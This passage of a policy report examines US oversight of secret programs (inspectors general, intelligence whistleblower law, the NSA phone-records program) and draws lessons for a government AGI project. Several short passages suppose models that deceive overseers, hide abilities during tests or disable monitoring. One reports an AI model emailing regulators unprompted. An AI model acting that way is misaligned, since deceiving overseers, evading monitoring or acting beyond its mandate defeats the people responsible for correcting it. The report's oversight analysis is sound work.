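Helgerson's job was safe largely because the President did not want to remove him. Within two months in the spring of 2020, President Trump removed or replaced two permanent and two acting inspectors general, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General*. One of them was Michael Atkinson, the inspector general of the Intelligence Community, who had told Congress about the whistleblower complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. The law required the President to give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons. *Presidential Removal of IGs Under the Inspector General Act*, also from the Congressional Research Service, describes how Trump gave notice each time he removed a permanent inspector general, but the only reason he gave was that he no longer had "confidence" in the official.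 He also put Atkinson on leave immediately, so the 30 days made little practical difference.

In 2022, Congress began requiring the President to give a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" for removing an inspector general (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2025). The President generally may not put an inspector general on leave during the notice period before removal, and a temporary replacement must come from an inspector general's office.

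On January 24, 2025, four days after returning to office, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including those of the Defense and Energy Departments. Each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", according to AccessWDUN (2025). The dismissals covered all but two of the cabinet departments that had an inspector general. Agency heads then cut off the officials' access to their computers and buildings. Grassley and Durbin, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Trump that Congress had received neither the notice of the dismissals nor the reasons for them, and asked for both.

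Eight of the dismissed officials sued, led by Robert Storch of the Defense Department. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025) reported that Judge Ana Reyes wrote on September 24, 2025 that it was "obvious" that Trump had broken the law. She still refused to reinstate the officials, because the President could give proper notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her view that losing 30 days of work is "not irreparable harm". She postponed the question of back pay until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, the case about the Federal Trade Commission. In July 2026, a few weeks after that decision, Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* still listed the lawsuit as ongoing.

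The ruling makes legal sense, but it leaves the notice law with almost no force. If the President ignores the law, he faces at most criticism from a court and perhaps an order for back pay. Within days of the dismissals, the legal website Lawfare (2025) predicted that the independence of inspectors general would depend less on legal protections than on whether Congress defended the inspectors general, and doubted that it would. Apart from letters like Grassley and Durbin's, Congress has done little.

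A case about two immigration judges could further weaken inspector general offices. In March 2026 the board that hears federal employees' appeals accepted the Justice Department's argument that the Constitution lets the President dismiss officials below the top rank without following civil service law. A federal appeals court agreed to hear the case with all its judges. A lawyer for the two immigration judges told CBS News (*Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*) that the argument could let the President dismiss every civil servant at will. He has an interest in describing it broadly, but if he is right, a President who disliked an inquiry could dismiss the auditors working on it without removing the inspector general.

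### The offices since then

The Senate confirmed Peter Thomson as the CIA's inspector general in 2025, and by early 2026 it had also confirmed Christopher Fox for the Intelligence Community and Platte Moring for the Defense Department. An acting head took over the Energy Department's office after the dismissals. The President may choose an acting head from any inspector general's office, and by September 2025 he had replaced the acting heads of three offices, according to Government Executive. One of those replaced, René Rocque at the Education Department, had told Congress that officials were stonewalling her investigation of staff cuts.

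The offices also depend on the administration for money. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld funds from the council that coordinates the inspectors general, and several of their public websites went offline. The budget office released some of the money the next month after senators from both parties complained. Inspectors general can tell Congress if a proposed budget would substantially inhibit their work, but this did not help when officials withheld money that Congress had already approved.

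The Pentagon inspector general's office still produced an unwelcome report under an acting head. It investigated Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for sending details of planned air strikes in Yemen over Signal, a commercial messaging app. Hegseth refused an interview and sent a written statement, but he did not stop the inquiry, which he could have done because it concerned operational plans. The report, published in December 2025, found that he had put American forces at risk. Stopping the inquiry would have been embarrassing, because the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee had asked for it and a magazine had already printed the messages. If an AGI project were secret, nobody outside it would know enough to ask for an inquiry.

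### A special inspector general for an AGI project

In her plan for a government AGI project, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an internal audit team that would look for flaws in the project's safety methods. One of her options is a Special Inspector General, a type of office Congress has created for single programs such as the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank bailout. Her main reason is that she doubts the existing inspectors general or the Government Accountability Office have the technical knowledge to test an AGI project's risk management.

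Atkinson also warned, in an opinion piece for The Information written after he lost his post, that the government was spending far too little on overseeing AI compared with developing it. He had already raised this in April 2019 as an "urgent concern", the legal term for a serious problem that Congress should hear about. He cited about $342 billion of AI spending in 2021, but that figure covers companies' AI software, hardware and services, so it does not show how large the gap was inside the intelligence agencies. He was probably right about the gap, though, and in one respect the law makes it worse. The Intelligence Community's inspector general can pay outside experts no more than the top daily rate on the ordinary federal pay scale, while AI companies pay leading researchers many times as much. A special inspector general would need an exemption from that limit, because even good auditors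 could not understand the training logs without such experts.

The Afghanistan office is an encouraging precedent in some ways. Congress set it up in 2008, and the law forbade Defense and State Department officials to prevent any of its audits or investigations. It published blunt reports every quarter for years. But in January 2015 the American-led military command in Kabul classified figures on the strength and readiness of the Afghan army that the office had been publishing for six years. The command released most of them within days, after newspapers reported the change. In 2019 the command stopped assessing which districts the Afghan government controlled, saying the assessments were of little use to its commander, so the office had no new assessments to request. In 2022 the State Department refused to cooperate with the office's inquiry into the collapse of the Afghan government, arguing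 that the subject was outside the office's remit. The office closed in January 2026, as Congress had decided.

An AGI project could evade its inspector general in similar ways. Managers could stop running the test that shows whether a model deceives its overseers, or claim that a model used for intelligence analysis was not part of the project. The law should therefore list the safety tests the project must run and record, and give the inspector general authority over every model trained on the project's computers. Officials should have to admit the inspector general to each new compartment on the day they create it. The office should last as long as the project's models are in use, even after training ends.

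The defense secretary's power to stop an inquiry should not apply to this office. If Congress insisted on a security exception, it could require the President to personally sign any order stopping an inquiry, send the reasons to the committees within a day, and renew the order every month. The inspector general should also report directly to Congress. At the CIA, even reports of "particularly serious or flagrant problems" go first to the director, who has seven days to pass them on. An AI incident could get much worse in that time.

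Protecting the inspector general from the President would be much harder. The *Slaughter* decision makes it doubtful that Congress could forbid a dismissal, and Reyes's ruling shows how little a notice rule does by itself. The spending rule suggested for the safety board could help here too. The CIA's inspector general already has to certify twice a year whether the office has had full access to the information it needs. Congress could also make funding for an AGI project's largest training runs depend on a recent certificate of full access, signed by a Senate-confirmed inspector general. The President would then delay those runs by dismissing the inspector general, and managers would delay them by withholding the logs.

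Such a certificate would give the inspector general some power to stop the work, but only when auditors were denied access. The signature would mean that the auditors had seen everything they asked for, so a dangerous model could still pass. Someone with the authority and the technical knowledge to judge the model, such as a safety board, would have to decide whether to train it.

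## Whistleblowers who hold security clearances

The CIA's inspector general learned of the secret interrogation program only because the head of the clandestine service told his office about it. In an AGI project, the first person to notice a danger would probably be an engineer reading a model's logs, and the outside safeguards would depend on whether the engineer could tell anyone. A person with a security clearance usually commits a crime by giving classified information to a reporter but can lawfully give it to an inspector general, and Congress has set up a procedure for passing it from there to its own intelligence committees.

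### The lawful route to Congress

The main whistleblower law for federal employees, which Congress passed in 1989, excludes the intelligence agencies. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 filled part of this gap for the agencies' employees and contractors. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024) describes the act as a process for making complaints while keeping secrets safe. Despite its name, the act did not protect anyone from retaliation.

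The act covers an "urgent concern", meaning a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity. Lying to Congress about such an activity also counts, as does punishing someone for reporting an urgent concern. The definition excludes differences of opinion about public policy.

The employee takes the complaint to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. The inspector general then sends it to the head of the agency, who has 7 days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. At the NSA and three other Pentagon intelligence agencies, the agency's own inspector general can receive the complaint and has 7 days to pass it to the Defense Department's inspector general. So Congress should normally hear within about a month. However, according to the text in PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with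 Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community*, a 2024 amendment changed the start of the 14 days to the date the employee confirms an intention to tell Congress, and an employee who does not know this could wait much longer.

If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, or does not pass it on accurately, the employee may contact the committees directly. The employee must first notify the agency head through the inspector general, then obtain and follow the head's directions on protecting the secrets. The law sets no deadline for those directions and does not say what the employee may do if the inspector general finds the complaint credible but the agency head does not forward it. Courts may not review any of these decisions. In the meantime, the employee may tell a committee member that the complaint exists and when it was filed, but not what it says.

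This route might not cover an AGI project, because training a model is not obviously an intelligence activity. If the Energy Department ran the project, the ordinary whistleblower law would normally cover its employees, who could appeal a dismissal to a board and then to a court. They could also take some classified information to Congress, if an agency outside the intelligence community had classified it and it revealed no intelligence sources or methods. But the President can exclude an office from the ordinary law by determining that its main function is foreign intelligence, and might try this with a project whose models also analyzed intercepted messages.

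### Retaliation, clearances and contractors

Protection from reprisals came later, through a 2010 law, a 2012 directive by President Obama, and laws passed in 2014 and 2018. The executive branch enforces these rules on its own agencies. An employee who suffers a reprisal complains to the agency's inspector general, who can recommend that the agency undo it. The agency head must consider the recommendation but may reject it. The employee can then ask the inspector general of the Intelligence Community for an outside review. According to ODNI's *Making Lawful Disclosures*, contractors can request this review too. That inspector general decides whether to convene a three-member panel, and the agency may also reject the panel's advice. DeVine notes that an employee who loses a clearance in reprisal has no right to sue under the 2014 law.

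Taking away a clearance is an especially effective punishment because it can look like routine security. An engineer without a clearance cannot enter the compartment, and so usually loses the job as well. The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy refused a clearance to Thomas Egan, a laborer at a submarine base, because of his criminal record, and then dismissed him because his job required a clearance. The Supreme Court held, five to three, that the board hearing his appeal could not review whether the Navy was right to refuse, reasoning that deciding whom to trust with secrets belongs to the executive branch. Egan was not a whistleblower, but lower courts later applied the ruling to employees who said they had lost their clearances for reporting wrongdoing.

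The 2014 law forbids agencies to revoke a clearance as a reprisal and requires them to let employees appeal. Employees should keep their jobs during the appeal, but only "to the extent practicable". The agency also wins if it can show that it would probably have made the same decision anyway. Security reviews look at debts, drinking, foreign contacts and careless handling of documents, so a hostile manager could often find a plausible reason to revoke a clearance.

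If companies did the work, most of the project's researchers would be contractors. Two federal laws protect contractors' employees who report wrongdoing or a danger to the public, and let them sue if their employers retaliate. But neither law applies to the intelligence agencies, according to National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026). In 2013, Edward Snowden gave NSA documents to journalists and said that the official channels did not protect contractors. Intelligence contractors got their own protection from firing only in 2018, and it relies on the same internal reviews.

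On November 20, 2026, President Trump ordered contractors to notify the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch, and to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. Companies that disobey could lose their contracts. The order does not mention employees and leaves the whistleblower laws unchanged, but a company facing that threat may retaliate against an employee who talks to a committee.

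Some employees may not know that they have a lawful way to report wrongdoing. Wagner (2026), in *Watchdog*, reports a finding that the NSA's nondisclosure agreements do not comply with whistleblower law and that the agency routinely fails to teach its workers their rights. The administration was then considering a standard nondisclosure agreement for employees across the government.

### How far three complaints got

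Thomas Drake, a senior executive at the NSA, tried most of the official channels. After the September 2001 attacks, he objected that the agency was collecting Americans' communications without warrants. He also thought it was wasting money on Trailblazer, a data system built by contractors. The NSA had rejected a cheaper system with privacy protections. Drake told his superiors, the agency's lawyers and congressional staff. When several former colleagues complained about Trailblazer to the Defense Department's inspector general in 2002, he became an important witness.

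The inspector general's audit, finished in 2004, supported much of the criticism, but it was classified. The NSA did not abandon Trailblazer until 2006, after spending more than a billion dollars, and the surveillance continued. Drake's warnings had reached the right offices but produced no public result, and he began talking to a reporter at the Baltimore Sun. He says he gave her nothing classified. FBI agents raided his home in 2007, and in 2010 prosecutors brought ten charges carrying up to 35 years in prison. Their case collapsed days before the trial. Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, exceeding his authorized use of a computer, and got probation and community service. By then he had lost his clearance and his career. John Crane, a former senior official in the inspector general's office, later alleged that his colleagues had helped to expose Drake to the investigators.

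The 2019 complaint about Ukraine reached Congress, but not by the intended route. An intelligence employee reported that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, who was then running for president. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general of the Intelligence Community, found the complaint credible and urgent and sent it to the acting director, Joseph Maguire, on August 26. Maguire consulted the White House, whose lawyers said executive privilege covered much of it. On September 3 the Justice Department advised that the complaint was not an urgent concern, because the President's call was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority (Justice Department's *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, 2019), and Maguire did not forward it.

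The complaint had stalled with the director, and the law provides no remedy for that. Atkinson got around this with a separate provision, which requires the inspector general to tell the committees about an unresolved dispute with the director. Once the committees knew the complaint existed, they demanded it. Maguire forwarded it on September 25, a month after he received it and after the White House had released a record of the call.

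In 2022 Congress gave inspectors general "sole authority" within the executive branch to decide what counts as an urgent concern, which should prevent the Justice Department from overruling them again. An inspector general could still adopt the department's narrow reading and decide, for example, that a President's order to continue a training run after a failed safety test was not an intelligence activity.

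The third complaint concerned Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence. On May 21, 2025, an intelligence employee alleged that someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified report for political reasons, and that an agency's legal office had failed to report a possible crime. The acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, thought the matter would be urgent if true, but she could not tell whether it was credible. The employee then chose to go directly to the committees. *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026) reports that Johnson later received new evidence and decided on June 9 that the first allegation did not appear credible, but could not assess the second.

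The employee still wanted to take the complaint to the committees, but needed security directions from Gabbard's office to do so. The inspector general's office asked for them at least once a month. In December Gabbard told the new inspector general, Christopher Fox, that she had not known about the problem. According to CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* (2026), she gave final approval on January 30, 2026, and Fox hand-delivered the complaint to Congress on February 2. The Wall Street Journal had just revealed that the complaint existed. A few congressional leaders and their staff could read it but had to give it back.

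Gabbard's office blamed the delay on a long legal review and a government shutdown, according to Associated Press' *Complaint accuses Gabbard of playing politics with intelligence, which spy agency rejects* (2026). That may be partly true, since Fox called the intelligence the most sensitive his office had ever received in such a complaint. He also said he would probably not have treated the matter as urgent. The Republican chairman of the House committee, Rick Crawford, agreed that the complaint was not credible. But the direct route exists for complaints that an inspector general does not find credible, so even a weak complaint should have reached the committees. For eight months, the accused official's own office controlled the last step. When the employee's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, offered to brief lawmakers, Gabbard's general counsel warned that he or his client could face criminal charges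 if they revealed secrets improperly, according to Associated Press' *Gabbard’s office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress* (2026).

A Senate bill would fix some of this. It would require inspectors general to give whistleblowers security directions within seven days, and agencies to tell the committees when they refer an intelligence employee for prosecution, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Congress often passes the intelligence bill as part of the annual defense bill, whose prospects looked uncertain in November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

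### What AI employees would lose

A California law, SB 53, has given some protection to employees of private AI laboratories since January 2026. It covers only staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. A developer of the most advanced models may not punish covered employees for reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority or their managers. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. Employees can sue, and once they show that the report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers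 must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

No federal law does the same for AI workers yet. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would let workers take warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* says those who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups have backed the bill and that AI companies' alleged use of restrictive nondisclosure agreements discourages people from speaking up. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* showed the bill still in committee in July 2026. If Congress does not pass it before new members take their seats on January 3, 2027, someone will have to introduce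 it again.

A safety researcher in San Francisco who finds that a model has been hiding its abilities during tests can now call the attorney general's office, and she can sue if her employer fires her for it. If the government hired the laboratory for a national project and classified the tests, the same call would probably be a crime, because nobody in the attorney general's office has access to the compartment. California's SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful federal activity and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

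| Researcher's position | Whom she can tell | What she can do about retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| At a private laboratory in California, on the safety staff | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers | Sue in court |
| At a contractor for a civilian agency | Inspector general, Congress and some others, within the secrecy rules | Complain to the inspector general, then sue |
| At a contractor for an intelligence agency | Inspector general, managers, intelligence committees under security directions | Seek internal review, then possibly a panel |

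Federal employees and contractors can lawfully show classified evidence to an inspector general, an advantage the researcher now lacks. A statute for a national project should combine that access with the right to sue. Judges already handle secret evidence in criminal cases, and they could decide whether a reprisal took place without publishing how the model works. *Egan* would be an obstacle if the reprisal were the loss of a clearance. Congress could at least require the project to keep paying the employee until an outside panel had ruled.

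### Does an uncertain AI danger count?

Federal whistleblower laws protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that this wording fits AI, because experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are and when they might occur. For example, an engineer may be able to show that a model disabled its monitoring in three of two hundred test runs, but not that the model would hurt anyone.

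A federal appeals court set out the usual questions in 2010, in the case of Teresa Chambers, a police chief whom the government had fired after she told a newspaper that staff shortages were making parks less safe. The court asked how likely the harm was, when it might happen and how serious it would be. The engineer has a strong case that the harm would be serious, but a weak one on its likelihood and timing. Still, employees need only a reasonable belief that their information shows such a danger, so a judge might accept three serious failures in two hundred runs as enough. The engineer would have to risk a career without knowing whether a judge would.

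Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophe. The proposal would cover the engineer, but also someone who leaked model weights to a rival country because they sincerely believed a balance of power was safer. Such a broad standard therefore makes sense only for reports to people authorized to receive the secrets, where a false alarm would take up a few hours of some officials' time.

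Congress could also spare engineers much of the argument about probability by making the project's written safety limits binding regulations. The law protects reports that a law, rule or regulation was violated, and these are easier to support than predictions. If one of the limits forbade training a model that had tampered with its monitoring, the engineer would only need to point to the logs. Managers would also find it harder to dismiss the complaint as a policy disagreement.

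### Formal dissent, and who would be left to dissent

Many safety disputes involve no wrongdoing. Two competent engineers may read the same test results differently, and the one who loses the argument needs somewhere to take it. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's differing professional opinion process as a model. An employee submits a technical objection in writing, and a panel of three reviews it. The panelists should have the right expertise and come from outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can stay anonymous by having a surrogate represent them, and can appeal the decision. Many other agencies' dissent channels only pass an opinion to senior officials, who can ignore it.

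The process does not guarantee quick answers. In 2013 Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used it to argue that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that key equipment could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The agency rejected his objection and then his appeal in 2014. The agency may well have been right, but the plant kept running throughout, and an AGI laboratory could finish several training runs in that time. So in an AGI project, a serious objection should delay the disputed step until a panel gives a first answer, perhaps within three days. One stubborn employee could still hold up the work, but a short deadline and a ban on filing the same objection twice would limit the delay.

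Contractors would also need access to this process and protection when they use it. The Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal employees' whistleblower complaints, has said it is "untested" whether existing law covers people who use dissent channels. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that fear of retaliation has often kept people from using these channels.

All of these procedures assume that people do the work. A project that used AI agents for most of its research might employ only a few dozen people with access to the important systems. Anonymity would offer little protection, because if only four people had seen a log, managers could easily guess which of them had reported it. Those four might also know less than engineers do now if they read only the agents' summaries. Helgerson's staff at the CIA could interview more than a hundred people and compare their accounts, which would be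 impossible in a laboratory like this.

AI agents could perhaps report problems themselves. Anthropic said in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed regulators without being asked when testers gave it wide access and evidence of fraud. An agent does not fear for its job and can read far more logs than a person. But it can misunderstand what it sees, managers can retrain it to keep quiet, and several agents built from the same model could share the fault they were supposed to report. Their reports would be least reliable in the most dangerous case, when the model is deceiving its overseers. Agents' warnings should go automatically to the inspector general as well as to managers, but investigators should treat them as leads to check.

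The law would therefore also have to keep some people in the laboratory. It could forbid any large training run unless a minimum number of cleared engineers, some of them employed by the safety board, had access to the raw logs and time to read them. This would slow the project and cost money. The engineers could not read everything that thousands of agents wrote, so they would have to work from samples, which the project's managers should not choose.

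## The NSA telephone-records program: secret oversight by Congress and a court

A whistleblower who follows the rules can take a secret as far as the congressional intelligence committees. It is less clear what the committees can then do with it. The best evidence comes from a secret National Security Agency (NSA) program that a few members of Congress and a few federal judges knew about for years before the government confirmed it in June 2013. Soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NSA began collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The records showed the numbers, date and length of each call, but not what people said.

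### Who knew about the program

President George W. Bush authorized the collection in October 2001 without asking a court, as part of a larger program that also intercepted some Americans' international calls and emails. That month officials briefed four members of Congress, the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees. Royce Lamberth, the presiding judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, learned of the program in January 2002, his successor, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, in May, and the NSA's inspector general in August. The government did not brief the court's other judges until January 2006, after the New York Times had revealed the wiretapping.

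These people could do little with what they knew. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter saying he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the program because the secrecy rules stopped him from consulting his staff. He kept a sealed copy to prove that he had objected. The two presiding judges tried to keep information from the program out of ordinary warrant applications, but nobody had asked them to rule on the program itself. When the inspector general asked to read the Justice Department's legal opinion, Cheney's lawyer refused.

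For about the first year and a half, only one lawyer in the office that wrote the legal opinion was allowed to know about the program. His successors decided that parts of it had no adequate legal basis, and in March 2004 the Justice Department's leaders threatened to resign. The government then asked the surveillance court to approve its bulk collection of internet records, and the court did so that July. The court approved the bulk collection of telephone records in May 2006.

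### A hearing with one side

Congress created the surveillance court in 1978, after Presidents had ordered wiretaps on their own authority. Its judges come from the ordinary federal courts and sit in secret, and while the program ran they normally heard only from government lawyers. To collect the phone records, the government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records "relevant" to an investigation. It argued that records of nearly all calls were relevant, because analysts could not know in advance which ones terrorists had made.

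According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), the government's legal memorandum did not address the fact that Section 215 let the FBI receive records, while these records would go to the NSA. Nor did it explain how the law allowed a court to order companies to hand over future records every day. It also did not mention another federal law, which forbids phone companies from giving customers' records to the government except in listed circumstances that do not include Section 215 orders. The government raised that problem with the court only in late 2008, whereas an opposing lawyer would probably have raised it at the start.

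Judge Malcolm Howard approved the application on May 24, 2006, in a ten-page order. The court renewed the approval about every ninety days, but until August 2013 no judge wrote an opinion explaining why the program was legal.

### The 2009 violations

The court's main protection was a rule that analysts could search the records for a number only if they had a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was linked to terrorism. From that number they could move to every number in contact with it, then to those numbers' contacts, and then one step further. If each phone had contact with a hundred others, the third step could reach a million phones, so the protection depended heavily on the choice of the first number.

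The NSA had been breaking this rule since the court's first order. It ran an "alert list" that automatically compared incoming records with numbers that interested its analysts. On March 2, 2009, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) found that only 1,935 of the 17,835 identifiers on the list in January had met the legal standard. Yet in an August 2006 report, the NSA had told the court that every foreign number on the list met it. The NSA lawyer who drafted the report had asked colleagues to check that everything in it was "absolutely true", but nobody corrected the error, and the court received similar descriptions for more than two years. The error came to light after Justice Department lawyers discussed the alert list at an NSA briefing on January 9, 2009, according to the U.S. government's (2009) explanation to the court.

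The NSA said some of its staff had thought that the rule applied only to "archived" records, not to records that were still arriving. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this "strains credulity". In a separate violation, over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts searched the records using 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers without realizing which database they were in. The NSA retrained its analysts and changed the software, but two analysts then used another 280 unapproved numbers. A second automated tool had been searching the records improperly until February 18, 2009. The NSA's director admitted that no single person had fully understood the system. Walton concluded that the rules protecting Americans' records had "never functioned effectively".

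The practical harm seems to have been limited. The NSA reviewed the 275 intelligence reports it had produced from the records and found none that came from searching an unapproved number. The privacy board later found no evidence of bad faith. But an AGI laboratory could also misdescribe its systems without anyone intending to lie, and an overseer who looked only for dishonesty would miss the error.

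Walton let the NSA keep collecting records but stopped it from searching them without the court's permission in each case, except to deal with an imminent threat to life. He thought halting the collection would be imprudent because the government had repeatedly said it was vital to national security. He had just written that he no longer had confidence in the government's handling of the program and that the court "must rely heavily on the government" to monitor it, but he also had to rely on the government's word about the program's value. The NSA reported more violations that April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, and by the end of October its analysts were searching the records again under adjusted rules.

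### Snowden and the reforms

Some legislators tried to warn the public. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the intelligence committee, asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden knew this was false but could not say so in public without revealing the program. On June 5 the Guardian published the first documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, and the government confirmed the program within days. Prosecutors charged Snowden under the Espionage Act, and he has lived in Russia since.

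Congress had given the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board its present form in 2007, but the board had no members until August 2012, and its first chairman took office about a week before the leak. After the leak, thirteen senators and President Obama asked the board to investigate. The agencies cooperated fully and gave it classified court opinions, and it published its report in January 2014. By three votes to two, its members concluded that Section 215 did not authorize the program. They found no terrorism investigation into a threat to the country whose outcome the program had changed. Five outsiders with clearances could therefore determine within months how valuable the program was, a question Walton had left to the government, but they started only after the leak.

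A federal appeals court also ruled the program unlawful in May 2015, and in June Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act. Under the act, the phone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to ask for those connected to specific numbers. The surveillance court had to name at least five outside advocates who could receive classified information. It must normally appoint one of them when a case raises a new or significant question of law, unless a judge decides that this is not appropriate.

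The reform did not solve the technical problem. In 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting all the call records it had obtained under the new system, because the companies had sent some that it had no right to receive. It stopped using the system, and the authority lapsed in 2020. The outside advocates have had more success. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) describes how one of them warned the court about the risk of exposing Americans' identities when the government vets people at the border. The court then limited what the NSA could share. The post argues that the limits may go too far, but the advocate's concern might never have come up in a hearing with only government lawyers.

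### The privacy board since January 2025

On January 21, 2025, the White House told the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to resign within two days or be dismissed. The dismissals left only Beth Williams, a Republican, on a board that needs three members for a quorum. Two of the Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, the case went to Judge Walton, who had written the 2009 order. He reinstated them in May 2025, but an appeals court suspended his ruling on July 1. The appeals court then waited for the Supreme Court to decide *Trump v. Slaughter*, which ended Federal Trade Commission members' protection from removal.

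A panel heard the appeal in November 2026. The members' lawyer argued that Congress showed it wanted an independent board when it took the board out of the Executive Office of the President (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). Since the board can only investigate and advise, the case may show whether a purely advisory overseer can keep any protection from removal after *Slaughter*.

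Before the board lost its quorum, its members adopted a policy that lets the staff issue reports as long as one member remains. Williams has said this leaves the board better placed than in earlier periods without a quorum. In April 2026 the staff published a report on Section 702 of the surveillance law, which lets the government collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants and also picks up messages from Americans. The staff largely praised the power and worried that the FBI might be searching for Americans' information too rarely, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Such searches had fallen from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025, so the worry has some basis. But with only one member left, no other member can publish a disagreement, as two did with the majority in 2014. Wyden (2026)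 complained that the staff report left out a secret interpretation of Section 702 that the board had covered in a classified annex in 2023, though few people can check whether he is right.

### Congress, its auditors and the court on the four tests

| | Congressional committees | Government Accountability Office | Surveillance court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the secret work? | When officials brief them | Often in defense, rarely in intelligence | What the government files |
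| Reports outside the chain of command? | Yes, but mostly in secret | Yes, to Congress | Only after officials declassify its opinions |
| Survives displeasure? | Yes | Largely | Yes |
| Can stop the work? | By law or budget | No | Yes, within its jurisdiction |

Congress, the courts and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) are all harder for a President to punish than the safety board or an inspector general. Voters choose legislators, and federal judges hold office for life. The head of GAO serves a fifteen-year term, and only Congress can remove him. In May 2025 GAO refused to admit a team from the Department of Government Efficiency, the President's cost-cutting office, because GAO belongs to Congress. That summer, House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's budget by about half, but the cut did not become law.

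GAO's access to information is the weaker point. GAO may demand most agency records and sue if an agency refuses, but it cannot sue over activities the President has designated as foreign intelligence. A 2011 directive also generally bars intelligence agencies from giving GAO information about their core work, such as collection and analysis. GAO could therefore probably audit an AGI project in the Energy Department, where it already reviews nuclear weapons programs, but it would struggle to audit the same project if the NSA ran it.

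The Pentagon must report its most restricted programs to the defense committees every year. But the defense secretary can waive this requirement for a program and tell only the chair and senior minority member of each committee, so perhaps eight legislators would know about a military AGI project. They could not be prosecuted for revealing the project in a floor speech or at a hearing. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into the record of a subcommittee hearing. The House or Senate could still punish a member who revealed the project, and the member would probably lose access to secrets.

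Congress can stop a program if enough members know about it and agree to stop it. In July 2013, seven weeks after the Guardian's first story, the House came within twelve votes of cutting off money for the telephone program. Two years earlier, Congress had renewed Section 215 after the House intelligence committee failed to share with other members a classified paper describing the bulk collection.

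### What an AGI project should borrow

The surveillance court accepted a false description for more than two years because its judges relied on reports and had no engineers to examine the NSA's computers. An engineer who could compare the alert list with the list of approved numbers would have found the problem quickly. An AGI project's overseers need their own engineers, with access to the running systems and the right to test them. For example, the law might forbid connecting a "deployed" model to the internet, and managers might decide that a model used only by their own researchers is not deployed, much as the NSA decided that new records were not "archived". The project's reports would be accurate by its own definitions, but an engineer would see that the model was connected to the internet.

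If Congress gave a secret court a role, it should appoint a permanent opposing advocate with clearances and a technical staff. The advocate should take part in every application for a major training run and be able to appeal, which the surveillance court's outside advocates cannot do themselves. The court should decide whether the project has met written conditions, because judges are poorly placed to decide whether a model is safe. Walton's remedy is also useful, since a court could let the project keep a model's weights but forbid anyone to run the model. Letting training continue would be riskier, because the model could become more capable before the court ruled.

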